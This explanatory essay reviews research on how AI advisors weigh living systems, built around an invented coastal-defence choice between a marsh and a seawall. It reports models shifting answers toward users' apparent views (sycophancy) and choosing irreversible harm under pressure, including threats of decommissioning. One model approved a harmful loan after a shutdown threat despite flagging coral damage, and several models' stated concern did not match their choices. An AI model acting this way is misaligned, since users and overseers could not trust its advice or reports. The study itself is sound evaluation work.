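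GPT-5.2's score of −0.045 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the model varied so little between prompts. It probably leans slightly toward synthetic sources on questions like these, but a gap of four or five percentage points would rarely change a recommendation unless two options were already close.

Differences between models are a bigger problem for correcting the bias with a fixed bonus. Such a bonus would push Claude Opus 4.5 further in the direction it already leans. The bonus could also go out of date quickly, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −0.143 and the newer 2.5 Flash scored +0.164. Training on internet text probably isn't enough to turn models against biology, because three of them lean the other way and their developers presumably used plenty of such text too.

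Northen and Wang analysed two models by field, Llama 3B and Qwen 3B, and in both the leaning was strongest in algorithms (−0.172 and −0.153). Even if these models are wrong about algorithms copied from animals, correcting them would not protect any animals. None of the four fields covers coastal defence, so the town's engineer can't use the scores to judge whether her advisor underrates marshes.

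### Training models to expect more

Northen and Wang next tried to raise the scores of Llama 3B and Qwen 3B by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. They assembled 100 sample abstracts about biological and bio-inspired methods, 47 from real papers and 53 made up. They compared these with about three million abstracts from the medical database PubMed and downloaded 6,636 papers that matched closely. They kept each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and turned some of the material into questions and answers.

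Llama 3B's score rose from −0.141 to −0.009 after training on a quarter of this collection. Qwen 3B's score rose from −0.111 to −0.057, still in the pro-synthetic range, after training on only 544 question-and-answer examples. Neither model's results on five standard tests of general ability changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

A modest amount of training can therefore change how a small model answers these questions, but the exact size of the change is less certain. During a longer run, Llama 3B's score rose to +0.063 and then fluctuated between −0.052 and +0.043. The paper also reports +0.028, +0.032 and +0.082 for what appear to be the same settings on the full collection. If the settings are the same, a difference of a few hundredths between two versions of a model may mean very little.

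The format of the texts made the most difference. Llama 3B scored +0.102 after training only on questions and answers, but −0.008 after training only on ordinary text. It may have mainly learned what kind of answer to give, rather than facts about silk and sponges that would justify higher estimates. Or questions and answers may teach those facts more efficiently. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't check whether the model's estimates became more accurate.

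There is reason to doubt that the models underrated biological solutions. Northen and Wang selected papers that emphasise biological problem-solving, and kept the sections where researchers usually explain why their idea is promising. They left out the methods sections, which would help a reader judge how well an experiment supports its conclusions. A model trained on thousands of hopeful introductions about concrete would probably rate concrete more highly, whether or not the higher rating was warranted.

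### Nobody knows the right score

Bioaligned Labs presents Llama 3B's rise from −0.141 to −0.009 as a 93% change, a figure that treats zero as the target. But zero is the right score only if biological and synthetic sources are equally likely to succeed. The group doesn't claim they always are, and cautions that a neutral model may not be best in every field.

The earlier invented case shows why the target matters. The model gave biological sources an average chance of 0.30 and synthetic ones 0.40. Whether it underrated biology depends on how often such sources really succeed:

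| Biological sources that succeed | Synthetic sources that succeed | Right score | What −0.10 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | The model underrates biology. |
| 30% | 40% | −0.10 | The model is accurate. |
| 20% | 40% | −0.20 | The model overrates biology. |

In the last two cases, training the model to score zero would make its predictions worse. A model that gave every source a 50% chance would also score zero, so a score of zero isn't evidence of knowledge.

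The wide spread of scores doesn't show that the biological and synthetic sources in each prompt were equally plausible. Northen and Wang intended them to be, and take the spread as a sign that they succeeded, but some models may just be better judges than others. If some people guess that a bridge is 80 metres long and others guess 120, we can't conclude that it is 100 metres long.

In the mantis-shrimp prompt, at least, the sources don't look equally plausible, because the biological ones are three particular structures and the synthetic ones are broad search methods. A patent database might contain thousands of materials, including some copied from shrimps, so an analyst with no prejudice against biology could reasonably give it better odds than the silk of one insect. To test for prejudice, the prompt would have to compare sources of similar breadth, such as one natural structure with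 one laboratory polymer, or a survey of natural materials with a survey of artificial ones.

The best argument that models underrate biology comes from algorithms. Northen and Wang find the models' scepticism there notable because biology has inspired successful methods, including neural networks (loosely modelled on brains) and genetic algorithms (modelled on evolution). A model that gave such ideas almost no chance would be making a mistake. But to compare biology's success rate with that of other approaches, we would also need to know how many algorithms modelled on animals turned out to be useless, and how often the other approaches failed.

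### Order, authorship and dates

In every prompt, the biological sources are A, C and E and the synthetic ones are B, D and F, so the biological source comes first in each pair. Northen and Wang acknowledge in their October 2026 study that models sometimes respond to the order of options as well as their content. If a model gives each source an estimate 0.02 lower than the one above it, only because of its place in the list, it will score +0.02 without any bias toward biology. If its estimates rise down the list instead, it will look biased toward synthetic sources. This effect may be small, but Northen and Wang could have measured it by swapping the letters.

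Claude Opus 4.5 helped write the prompts and scored highest, with the least variation of any model. Northen and Wang warn that it may have come first because the way it phrases questions matches the way it answers them. It may also have scored this way because it holds a consistent opinion. The simplest check would be to have people or several other models write new prompts and see whether Claude still comes first.

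The paper also gives conflicting dates for the tests. Its description of the method puts them all between late December 2024 and early February 2025, but a footnote says that GPT-5.2 was tested in January 2026. Most likely, the earlier dates should be a year later. The same footnote says that GPT-5.2 ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers less random, but the paper says elsewhere that every test used the default settings. These slips don't overturn the results, but they make the tests harder to repeat, especially since Northen and Wang didn't have exact version numbers for the commercial models.

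### Has anyone checked against real projects?

Bioaligned Labs has repeated the training on a larger model, Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters. *Phi-4-Instruct-Bioaligned* reports that the model's score on the same benchmark moved from −0.1195 to −0.0020, and *Phi-4-instruct-bioaligned-qlora* reports that the training used 6,160 examples. This makes it more likely that the method works beyond very small models. But the result comes from the same group and uses the same 50 prompts, so the prompts' problems apply here too. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

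Bioaligned Labs has also tested a version of Phi-4 as an "ecological advisor". *Phi-4-Instruct-Eco-Bioaligned* reports improvements on every listed measure across 104 prompts. The rating for explaining mechanisms rose from 1.204 to 1.779 out of 2, and the rating for tone from 1.175 to 1.837. Both qualities matter in an advisor, but a well-explained, pleasant recommendation can still lead a town to build something that fails, and the reported measures don't include whether any recommended project worked.

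Northen and Wang acknowledge that nobody knows how the stated probabilities relate to real decisions. They have since become more doubtful about part of the original idea. In their October study, they write that teaching models how useful biology is will probably not make them better stewards of the planet.

To test whether a model underrates biological solutions, researchers could collect descriptions of past biological and synthetic projects, remove the results and ask the model how likely each project was to succeed. If it gave the biological projects an average chance of 30% and half of them succeeded, it underestimated them by 20 percentage points. The researchers would need to make the same calculation for the synthetic projects, because a model that underestimates both groups by 20 points is too pessimistic about engineering in general rather than biased against biology.

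Such a test would be hard to run. Failed projects often go unreported, so the collection would probably contain too many successes. A model's training data may also include the results of well-known projects, in which case it could repeat those results instead of predicting them. For coastal defences, researchers could avoid both problems by using unpublished monitoring records from every marsh restoration and seawall in a region, or by asking for predictions now and checking them after several winters. The town's engineer would learn much more from the results than from a score for shrimps and silk.

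### Keeping value out of the prediction

Suppose such a test showed that an advisor underrates marshes, giving them a 60% chance of holding back a severe storm when the records suggest 70%. The developer should then correct the estimate to 70%. This changes *p* in the scoring formula but gives no reason to increase *w*, the value weight.

If retraining isn't possible, an engineer could make the adjustment herself, which is reasonable if the error is known and fairly constant. But the size of any error in the benchmark scores is unknown, and the scores often vary greatly between prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average score of +0.164 and a standard deviation of 0.166, so subtracting 0.164 from every result would overcorrect on many questions.

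Some people may want to go further and raise the marsh's estimated chance above 70%, because the marsh is full of living things and deserves the benefit of the doubt. This would misinform the council. Suppose the wall has a 90% chance of holding, a flood would cost £20 million and the marsh is £2 million cheaper to build. If the severe storm comes, the expected flood damage is:

$$\text{marsh: } 0.30 \times 20 = £6 \text{ million} \qquad \text{wall: } 0.10 \times 20 = £2 \text{ million}$$

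The marsh costs £2 million less to build than the wall but adds £4 million in expected damage, so it is £2 million worse overall. If the advisor instead reports an 85% chance for the marsh, its total expected damage appears to be only £3 million, and it looks £1 million better than the wall. The council would then choose the marsh without knowing that its flood risk is three times the wall's.

With the accurate figure, the council can still choose the marsh if it thinks the marsh's benefit to living things is worth more than £2 million. It will know what it is giving up and can prepare for the extra risk, perhaps by improving its flood warnings or raising the lowest houses. A probability adjusted to reflect someone's view of the marsh's worth would also mislead the people responsible for evacuation and insurance, who need to know how often the defence is likely to fail.

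Wrongly rejecting a marsh may be worse than wrongly building one, because the town may lose its chance to restore the habitat. If so, the council has a reason to build the marsh even when its chance of success is somewhat lower. The formula already accounts for this through the size (*s*) and weight (*w*) of the loss, so raising the probability as well would count the same concern twice.

People who value the marsh for its own sake also need accurate predictions. If an overly optimistic advisor recommends planting a marsh where the waves are too strong, it may wash away in its first winter, and the worms and birds that settled there will lose their habitat. If the town floods, other councils may be less willing to plant a marsh on a shore where one would have survived.

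## What models do when protecting nature has a cost

Even with accurate predictions, an advisor that ranks the wall against the marsh has to assign a weight to the mudflat's value, and it may use one that nobody chose. The weight a model states may not match the one it uses, so researchers have studied both how models answer attitude surveys and what they choose when sparing nature costs money or conflicts with an instruction.

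### Answers to a German survey

The German government has surveyed the public about the environment every two years since 1996. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 questions from the 2024 survey to 31 language models and compared the answers with those of 2,552 adults in Germany. Seven questions measure concern, for example by asking whether respondents are angry that Germany is missing its climate targets. The other ten measure judgement, for example by asking whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the environment's sake. Each group of questions gives a score from 0 to 10.

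Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the German average on both concern and judgement, and four scored below it on both. However, 22 were within one standard deviation of the public's results, a range that covers about 68% of Germans. Most models therefore scored like fairly pro-environment Germans, and few had scores that would be unusual in Germany. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference.

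These scores are weak evidence of whether a model gives weight to intrinsic value. Several of the questions mention future generations, health or quality of life, so someone who thinks that only people matter could strongly agree with them. A high score suggests that an advisor will express concern about the environment, but not that it will give weight to the worms in the mudflat for their own sake.

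A model also gives up nothing by answering a survey, so Kunkel and colleagues asked about prices as well. Most models recommended a price of €50 to €200 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, well below the €300 of damage that the German Environment Agency estimates. They also tended to recommend less than their own estimates of the economic damage. Their willingness to pay was only weakly related to their attitudes, so a model that expresses concern for nature won't necessarily put a high price on protecting it.

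The price answers are hard to rely on, though. When asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model could give amounts that differed by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question used billions or trillions. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between models on these answers. The attitude scores did match one kind of advice, in that models with higher judgement scores tended to recommend changes in heating, travel and diet that would save more carbon dioxide, but the user would bear the cost of those changes.

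### Answers that depend on who is asking

Kunkel and colleagues also tested whether three of the models would change their answers when users said who they were. They added a sentence such as "I am a CFO" to the questions and measured how far the model's two scores moved from their usual values:

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{change in concern})^2 + (\text{change in judgement})^2}$$

If a user's job lowered a model's concern score by 1.2 points and its judgement score by 1.6, the distance *d* would be 2. Averaged over six professional roles, the distance was 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2. All 31 models' usual scores were between about 6 and 10, so a shift of nearly two points is substantial. The answers tended to move toward the views that users seemed to hold, which researchers call sycophancy.

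The models weren't especially good at predicting those views. When users said they belonged to one of the German survey's five attitude groups, the models' answers missed that group's average by about two points. The models may have been adjusting their answers to predictions of what such people think. With only three models tested, we can't tell how common this is.

An AI advisor might give the mudflat on the town's shore less weight when an engineer mentions that she works for the port than when a resident mentions volunteering for a bird charity. Some adjustment would be reasonable if each had asked for a recommendation based on their own values. But if the birds matter for their own sake, they matter equally whoever is asking. The engineer is also working for the council, and her job title is poor evidence of what the council wants.

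The wording of a question can affect a model's advice as much as who asks it. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes and colleagues sent models 54,888 prompts. Some asked about policies that would cut emissions but harm something else, such as a threatened species. In one version the government was considering adopting the policy, and in another it was considering repealing it. The models were on average 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping things as they were than changing them, whichever option was better for the climate.

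Changing policy has drawbacks, so a small preference for the existing policy can be sensible. But a preference this strong suggests that the models had no firm view of how much the species was worth. If the council had provisionally approved the marsh, the models might favour it more when asked "Should we cancel the marsh?" than when asked "Should we replace the old bank with a marsh?"

Wynes and colleagues found a similar effect in advice about cars. Models were four times more likely to recommend an electric car to people who said they had owned one before. The models also recommended electric cars less often than people bought them in almost every region. Models that express more environmental concern than the public can therefore still give advice that is less environmentally friendly than the public's own choices.

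### What a model seems willing to pay

In a choice experiment, a survey method economists use to value habitats, people choose between plans that differ in cost and in what they protect. By varying the costs over many questions, economists can work out how much people will pay for another hectare of forest without asking them to name a price. Jaung (2026), in *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, describes using this method to compare people with language models.

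Jaung collected existing choice experiments from 21 countries on goods such as forests, clean air, wildlife habitat and waste reduction. He presented the same choices to three open models from 2024: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models' choices placed a higher value on environmental protection than people's did across countries and types of goods, though the models differed from one another. The gap was largest in Western countries. Jaung suggests that the models learned from text that reflects attitudes common in wealthy societies, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

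The models gave especially high figures for existence value (what people would pay for something to exist even if they never use it) and bequest value (what they would pay for later generations to inherit it). Both measure human preferences, so the high figures aren't evidence that the models recognise intrinsic value. If the council budgeted with a model's figure as the residents' existence value for wading birds, it would be assuming a preference the residents might not have.

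A model's willingness to pay can also be high for a reason that has little to do with nature. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies the usual statistical method to models that give travel advice. The method gives each option an attractiveness, *V*, and assumes that options with a higher *V* are chosen more often. For a plan that protects some hectares of marsh at a certain cost, a simple version is

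$$V = (a \times \text{hectares}) - (c \times \text{cost}), \qquad \text{willingness to pay per hectare} = \frac{a}{c}$$

Here *a* measures how strongly each hectare affects the choice, and *c* measures how strongly each pound of cost does. Suppose *a* is 0.06 and *c* is 0.02 for residents, so they would pay *a*/*c*, or £3, a hectare. If a model has the same *a* but a *c* of 0.005, its apparent willingness to pay is £12 a hectare. Hectares affect its choices as strongly as they affect the residents', but cost affects them less. People in these surveys don't pay anything either, and their answers can differ from what they would really pay. But they have experience of paying bills such as rent, while a model has no income to protect.

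For this reason, Jaung's result doesn't necessarily mean that the models care more about nature than people do, but it does suggest that the models would sometimes choose nature over money where people would not. Jaung points out who might lose from this. A model that recommends closing a fishing ground may be right about the fish, but a family that depends on the catch would be worse off. The same could happen to the family on the town's shore whose fields the tide would flood.

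Other experiments give mixed results. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave models surveys that researchers had given to investors. The models were more willing than the investors to give up financial returns for environmental, social and governance improvements, and the models' views varied much less. The surveys group nature with matters such as how a company treats its staff, so they don't isolate concern for living things.

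*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared how people and six models chose between flights. People picked the most environmentally friendly flight 28% of the time. Llama 3 and Claude 3 picked it about half the time, and the other four models between 0% and 17% of the time. Newer models may choose differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model is greener than its users, even when the models are trained on broadly similar text.

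### Choices under pressure

A model can also talk about nature in the right terms without reasoning well about it. In *What Stories Do Language Models Tell About Nature?*, Vallego, Tiernan and colleagues (2026) rated models' writing on points such as whether it left out harm to nonhumans. Automatic measures and more careful judgements sometimes disagreed, and the researchers concluded that ecological vocabulary doesn't guarantee ecological reasoning. An advisor could describe the mudflat as a precious web of life and then recommend burying it without considering the harm.

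Northen and Wang tested for this kind of mismatch in their October 2026 study. Models have to make decisions in this study, unlike in their March benchmark. The main test has 40 scenarios, and in 22 of them a model can choose an option that does irreversible harm for a near-term gain. Each scenario also includes an option that is good for everyone involved.

The models faced every scenario at six levels of pressure, from a neutral description to demands that they consider nothing but the business result. The breaking rate at each level is the share of the 22 scenarios in which the model chooses the irreversible option:

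$$\text{breaking rate} = \frac{\text{irreversible options chosen}}{22}$$

Northen and Wang compared a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters to three versions they had trained further on how people, the biosphere and AI systems support one another. "Untrained" below means only that a model lacked this extra training. The table shows how many irreversible options each version chose.

| Pressure on the model | Untrained | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
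|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Business target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One figure is all that counts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat of decommissioning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum pressure | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The untrained model's breaking rate rose from 0 to 77%, while the lightly trained version's reached only 4.5%. Northen and Wang could not have distinguished the two with a neutral description alone. The jump from 3 to 14 came when they told the model to ignore side effects, which suggests that harm had affected the untrained model's choices until then.

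All four versions went ahead in each of 16 separate cases where that was the right choice, such as controlling a crop pest or removing something that wasn't alive, so the trained versions weren't simply refusing to act. Results on a short test of general knowledge were also unchanged. Surprisingly, the most heavily trained version was the least resistant of the three trained versions. Northen and Wang speculate that the heavy training made the model fragile, but they haven't established why.

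The answer format also affected the results. The models in the table had to choose almost immediately. When they could write a short answer first, the untrained version chose 20 irreversible options at maximum pressure and the lightly trained one chose 7. Part of this effect may come from the scoring, since about half of these answers reached the length limit before stating a choice, and Northen and Wang then had to force one. But a town's advisor will normally explain its reasoning, so the 4.5% figure may make the training look more reliable than it would be in practice.

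### Results for 21 deployed models

To compare many models, Northen and Wang combine the six breaking rates into one summary score. The lowest and highest levels count half as much as the others. For the untrained Qwen model, the score is

$$\frac{(0.5 \times 0) + 0 + 0.091 + 0.136 + 0.636 + (0.5 \times 0.773)}{5} = 0.250$$

A score of 0 means a model never chose the irreversible option, and 1 means it always did. Scores for 21 publicly available models ranged from 0.000 to 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0.000, and the next five models scored between 0.114 and 0.232.

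The model with the highest score, 0.927, must have chosen irreversible harm in more than a quarter of the neutral cases. A model that never chose the irreversible option under the neutral description could score at most 0.9, even if it chose that option every time at the five higher levels. Northen and Wang say that models generally choose the green option when nobody puts pressure on them, but at least one of the models they tested often didn't.

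Northen and Wang also asked models to rate their concern for people, living systems and AI on a scale from 0 to 10, and flagged those whose choices fell well short of their stated concern. Of the 21 models, six were flagged, five were consistent, and ten didn't give a usable rating. Northen and Wang conclude that most deployed frontier models state high concern and then give way under pressure. Their figures show that many models give way, but they could compare choices with stated concern in only 11.

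These six models are the most direct evidence that a model's choices can be inconsistent with its stated concern for nature, because the same models gave both the ratings and the decisions. The German survey found that models' stated attitudes are often greener than the public's. Taken together, the results make it likely that some models express more concern than most people do and still choose irreversible harm when told to. But the two studies used different questions and only partly similar models, so they don't show how often this happens.

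### How much the scores can bear

Northen and Wang ran each test once. With only 22 scenarios, one different choice changes a breaking rate by 4.5 percentage points. The lightly trained version's result at maximum pressure was exactly that far from perfect.

The software that runs a model can also change its score. When Northen and Wang updated only one software library, the untrained model's score fell from 0.250 to 0.196. The scores of the three trained versions differed by at most 0.082, so a drop of 0.054 is large enough to matter. Northen and Wang accept that scores from different software can't be compared directly. The much larger gap between the untrained model and the trained ones is probably real, but the order of the trained ones is less certain.

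Northen and Wang keep the scenarios secret so that developers can't train models on them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check whether the "irreversible" options were really the wrong ones. Northen and Wang have released the trained models and the scoring code, so other researchers can at least run different scenarios on the same models.

Claude's involvement is another reason for caution. Claude models helped with the code, analysis and writing, and AI systems generated the scenarios, which people then reviewed. Claude models also got the two best scores. As with the March benchmark, Northen and Wang acknowledge that a test written with Claude's help might favour models from the same family. The comparison of the Qwen versions doesn't have this problem, because they all started from the same model.

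The scenarios also limit how well the scores measure concern for nature. Most combine human and natural welfare, so a model could avoid the irreversible option purely for people's sake. The harm can also be to the AI system's own ability to keep working, which is unrelated to living systems. And because one option is good for everyone, a model can protect living systems without giving up anything the scenario treats as valuable in the long run.

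Northen and Wang tried to separate these interests in another 64 scenarios, where an option that helped one of them could harm another. The lightly trained version, which had almost never broken in the main test, broke about 31% of the time even with a neutral description, and 37.5% at maximum pressure. The heavily trained version reached about 52%. These cases are the most like the town's choice, but Northen and Wang haven't yet reported which interest the models sacrificed, and a model that chose people's safety over a marsh could get the same score as one that did the opposite.

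### Why a popular weight could be wrong

A survey measures what people think, and people can be wrong about what matters, so a model that values nature more than the public does isn't necessarily biased. When most people regarded marshes as wasteland, a model that matched public opinion would have recommended draining them. If Taylor is right about the worth of organisms, the average German probably gives them too little weight, and the 19 models above the average might be closer to the truth. On Singer's view, any weight given to cordgrass itself is too high, however many people support it.

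An average can also fail to match anyone's view. Suppose half the town's residents would give the mudflat a weight of 0 and half would give it 10. An advisor that uses the average, 5, agrees with none of them. Using the German average, or the value from a choice experiment in another country, would be no better, since the town's residents may think differently.

Agreement with residents may still matter if the council wants a recommendation that reflects the town's values. Whether it does depends on who is entitled to set the weight given to living systems, regardless of whether that weight is correct.

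### Why a steady weight could be wrong

A model that keeps recommending protection under pressure may only give nature a larger weight, or be less willing to follow instructions, than a model that gives way. Its concern for nature isn't necessarily more genuine. Suppose one advisor values a hectare of mudflat at £20,000 and another values it at £50 million. If the council can move the wall for free and spare a hectare, both will recommend moving it and look equally protective. If moving the wall costs £1 million, only the second will recommend it. But the second would also recommend spending £40 million to spare the hectare, which would be enough to raise or move every house at risk.

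Northen and Wang's test can't detect this difference because each of their main scenarios has an option that is good for everyone. Someone who thinks the first advisor's weight is about right could reasonably be more worried by the second, even if the second never wavers. An advisor that always gives the mudflat zero weight is also consistent, but that doesn't make zero the correct weight.

Giving way isn't always a fault either, since a council may have good reason to ask for a comparison on cost alone. A model that obeys may still give the mudflat some weight. The breaking rate depends on both how much a model weighs the harm and how readily it follows instructions, so the researchers would have to vary these separately to learn which one had changed.

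A more informative test would gradually raise the cost of sparing the mudflat until the advisor recommended burying it. Researchers could then repeat the test with a different user, a different existing policy and stronger instructions. If the advisor always changed its recommendation at around £400,000, it would be giving the mudflat a stable weight. Researchers would still need a moral argument to decide whether £400,000 was too much or too little, but the engineer could tell the council about the figure, and the councillors could say whether they would pay that much.

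## Ways an advisor could give living systems weight

If councillors can see the figure an advisor puts on the mudflat, they can argue with it. Other designs would leave more or less to the council. The advisor could only report how each scheme affects living things, or it could also ask the council how much those effects matter. It could apply a default value that the council can change, or refuse to recommend schemes that cause certain irreversible losses. A developer would leave the council the least say by training a model to protect living systems so firmly that users can't persuade it otherwise.

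### The break-even weight

Suppose the seawall would cost 10 million euros and the marsh 12 million, and both would protect the town equally well. The marsh would add 40 hectares of habitat. These figures are invented, like the town's other figures, and for now they leave out the mudflat under the wall and the life in the fields. The marsh costs 2 million more, so it is the better choice only if each hectare of habitat is worth more than

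$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000 - 10{,}000{,}000}{40} = 50{,}000 \text{ euros}$$

This is the break-even weight, the value per hectare at which the two schemes are equal. If fishing and recreation in the marsh are worth 0.5 million euros, the habitat's value has to cover only the remaining 1.5 million, and the break-even weight falls to 37,500 euros per hectare.

Counting the lost fields raises the figure per hectare again. If the tide would destroy 40 hectares of field, and the council thinks a hectare of field matters a quarter as much as a hectare of marsh, the loss is equivalent to 10 hectares of marsh, which leaves a net gain equivalent to 30. Dividing 1.5 million by 30 gives 50,000 per hectare.

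The break-even weight depends mostly on costs and areas, which engineers and ecologists can check. People who disagree completely about intrinsic value can therefore still agree on the break-even weight, although it doesn't show what a hectare is worth.

### Reporting the effects

An advisor that only reports would tell the town something like this: "The wall would cover a strip of mudflat where wading birds feed. The marsh would create 40 hectares of habitat, but salt water would kill most of what now lives in the fields." The advisor would then compare cost and safety without giving the habitat a value.

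Nearly every position accepts that an advisor should report the effects on living things. Singer would want to know about the birds, and someone who thinks only people count would want to know about the fishing. Taylor would accept the report but think it wasn't enough, because the council could read about the worms and still give them no weight.

Engineers don't always label a habitat in their plans, which makes good reporting harder. In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang tested how models respond when the label is missing. They wrote 47 development proposals for a model acting as a risk analyst at an insurer and lender. In 27 of them, the project would do serious, lasting ecological harm for a modest gain, but the text described the site only as a visitor would see it. A peat bog, for example, was described as black, spongy ground that shook underfoot. With no pressure to approve,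 an ordinary open model, Qwen3.6-27B, turned down these proposals 99% of the time, so it could probably recognize the harm.

Rogers (2026), whose Biosphere Sentinel project aims to build an ecological advisor that a small organisation can afford to run, asked another open model six questions about biodiversity. Five of the answers showed competent reasoning. In the sixth question, Rogers correctly placed the Hells Canyon Wilderness in Arizona, but the model confused it with the more famous canyon on the border of Oregon and Idaho, and its whole answer was about whether the question was wrong. An advisor could make the same mistake with a little-known marsh that shares its name with a famous one.

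Even a good report can fail to change anything. When Northen and Wang threatened to decommission the Qwen model unless it approved enough loans, the model wrote in one memo that a trawler would probably be fishing over deep-sea coral, and then approved the loan. If the model's only job had been to report, the investment committee would at least have had the warning. But the committee might have ignored it, just as a council can ignore a paragraph about birds on page 14 of a report.

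### Asking the council

The advisor can make the report harder to ignore by connecting it to the decision: "The marsh costs 2 million euros more than the wall, and I have counted 0.5 million in benefits from fishing and recreation. The marsh is the better choice if you think the habitat is worth more than 37,500 euros a hectare apart from those benefits."

Councillors then don't have to name an exact value. One who values a hectare at well over 100,000 euros and one who values it at a few thousand at most can both vote immediately. The figure also helps them decide what to debate. If they all value a hectare at more than 37,500 euros, they can stop debating intrinsic value and check the costs instead, because an extra million euros in marsh costs would raise the break-even weight to 62,500.

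This design should appeal to economists and to people who want the town to make its own value judgements. Believers in intrinsic value can accept it too, because a councillor can answer on the marsh's behalf. A biocentrist may still object that a worm's worth doesn't depend on what a council thinks of it, and that the worms have no say in the decision.

The answer may also depend on how the advisor words the question. A cost of 1.5 million euros sounds high when described as 37,500 euros per hectare of mud, but low when described as 150 euros per home, across 10,000 homes, for a nature reserve. An advisor should give both versions. It should also ask about intrinsic value only when the answer could affect the choice. If the marsh were already cheaper, safer and better for wildlife than the wall, the question would waste the engineer's time.

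### A default the council can change

Some users want a single recommendation and won't answer questions. For them, the advisor could use a default value: "I have valued the habitat at 30,000 euros a hectare, which makes the wall better by 300,000 euros. Above 37,500 euros a hectare, the marsh is better. You can change the 30,000 figure."

This approach suits people who think leaving nature out amounts to valuing it at zero. Someone who thinks only sentient beings count could accept a default weight for the birds and set the cordgrass's weight to zero. Taylor might accept the approach as better than nothing, though he would dislike treating duties as prices.

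The main danger is that people tend to leave defaults alone, so a figure the council could change may in practice stay fixed. It therefore matters who chooses it. A figure from a public body that answers to voters would be easier to defend than one from the company that made the model. Whoever chooses it also has to avoid counting the same thing twice, and to decide what to do if they aren't sure that habitat has intrinsic value at all.

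### Counting the marsh twice

Economists call the benefits people get from nature "ecosystem services". These include fish, pleasant walks and flood protection. But the town's comparison already assumes that both schemes protect it equally well. If the advisor added a sum for the marsh's flood protection, it would count that benefit twice.

Existence value is a harder case. Suppose a survey finds that residents would together pay 0.6 million euros for the marsh to exist, even if they never visited it. The advisor adds this to the 0.5 million for fishing and recreation, then adds an intrinsic value of 25,000 euros a hectare, or 1 million in all. The total of 2.1 million exceeds the extra cost of 2 million, so the advisor recommends the marsh.

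Whether the advisor should have included the 0.6 million depends on why residents would pay. Some would enjoy knowing that the marsh was there, which is a benefit to them separate from whatever the marsh is worth in itself, so the advisor can count both. Others would pay because they think the marsh matters for its own sake. Their answers are estimates of the same value that the 25,000 euros represents, so adding them would count that value twice. If a stranger gives 10 euros to help rescue a trapped miner because the miner's life matters, nobody adds 10 euros to the value of the miner's life. If all the residents would pay only for the marsh's own sake, the correct total is 1.5 million and the wall is the better choice.

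Most surveys won't separate these motives, so the advisor should show the result with and without the 0.6 million. Before asking councillors what a hectare is worth, it should also tell them what it has already counted, or they may count the fishing again.

Some apparent double counting is harmless. An advisor can count a fish both as part of somebody's catch and as a creature with its own good, because the fisherman and the fish are different beneficiaries. Usually, one entry will be a benefit and the other a harm.

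### When the advisor isn't sure

In MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, the question is how someone should act when she doesn't know which moral view is right. Their main answer treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. She should give each view a credence, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true, and work out how choiceworthy each option would be if that view were true. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. She should then choose the option with the highest average:

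$$\text{expected choiceworthiness} = \sum_i c_i \times v_i$$

Here *c* is her credence in a view and *v* is the option's choiceworthiness on that view. Suppose the advisor gives a 20% chance to the view that the new habitat has intrinsic value, and an 80% chance to the view that it has none. If the value would be *V* euros a hectare on the first view, the marsh wins when

$$0.2 \times 40 \times V > 1{,}500{,}000, \qquad \text{so } V > 187{,}500 \text{ euros}$$

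The required value changes quickly with the credence:

| Chance that the habitat has intrinsic value | Value per hectare, if it does, for the marsh to win |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37,500 euros |
| 50% | 75,000 euros |
| 20% | 187,500 euros |
| 5% | 750,000 euros |

A simpler method would be to follow whichever view seems most likely. If the view that values the habitat had only a 20% chance of being true, the habitat would then count for nothing, however terrible its loss might be on that view. MacAskill and colleagues think this is reckless. Someone who is 51% sure that a choice is a minor matter and 49% sure that it could be gravely wrong should take the second possibility seriously.

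Following the most likely view also makes the result depend on how we divide views up. Suppose an advisor gives 40% to the view that only sentient beings count and 60% to the view that other living systems count too. It follows the second view and gives the cordgrass some weight. If we then split the 60% into 30% for biocentrism and 30% for ecocentrism, the sentience view becomes the single most likely one. The cordgrass loses its weight, even though the advisor still thinks it 60% likely that other living systems count.

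Averaging can also favour an option that isn't the best on any view. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a woman thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal or not at all. Each of two options would be extremely wrong on one view and fine on the other, while a third would be slightly wrong on both. They recommend the third. For the town, this might mean a low wall behind a narrow marsh, if that would avoid the worst outcome on every view without fully satisfying anyone.

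MacAskill and colleagues briefly apply their method to nature. A well-preserved natural environment has intrinsic value on some moral views and not on others, but they think it isn't bad in itself on any reasonable view. Anyone who is unsure which view is right therefore has some reason to promote it. This supports giving living systems a default weight above zero, but not any particular weight.

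They also warn against drawing quick practical conclusions, because one moral uncertainty can interact with another. For example, vegetarianism is not clearly the safe choice for someone who is unsure whether animals matter, because on some views it is good to bring animals with decent lives into existence, and farming does that. Creating the marsh might likewise be bad if its young fish would suffer more than they enjoyed. If the advisor gives a 5% chance to a view on which each hectare is as bad as it is good on the 20% view, the net weight falls to 15%, and the required value rises to 37,500 ÷ 0.15, or 250,000 euros.

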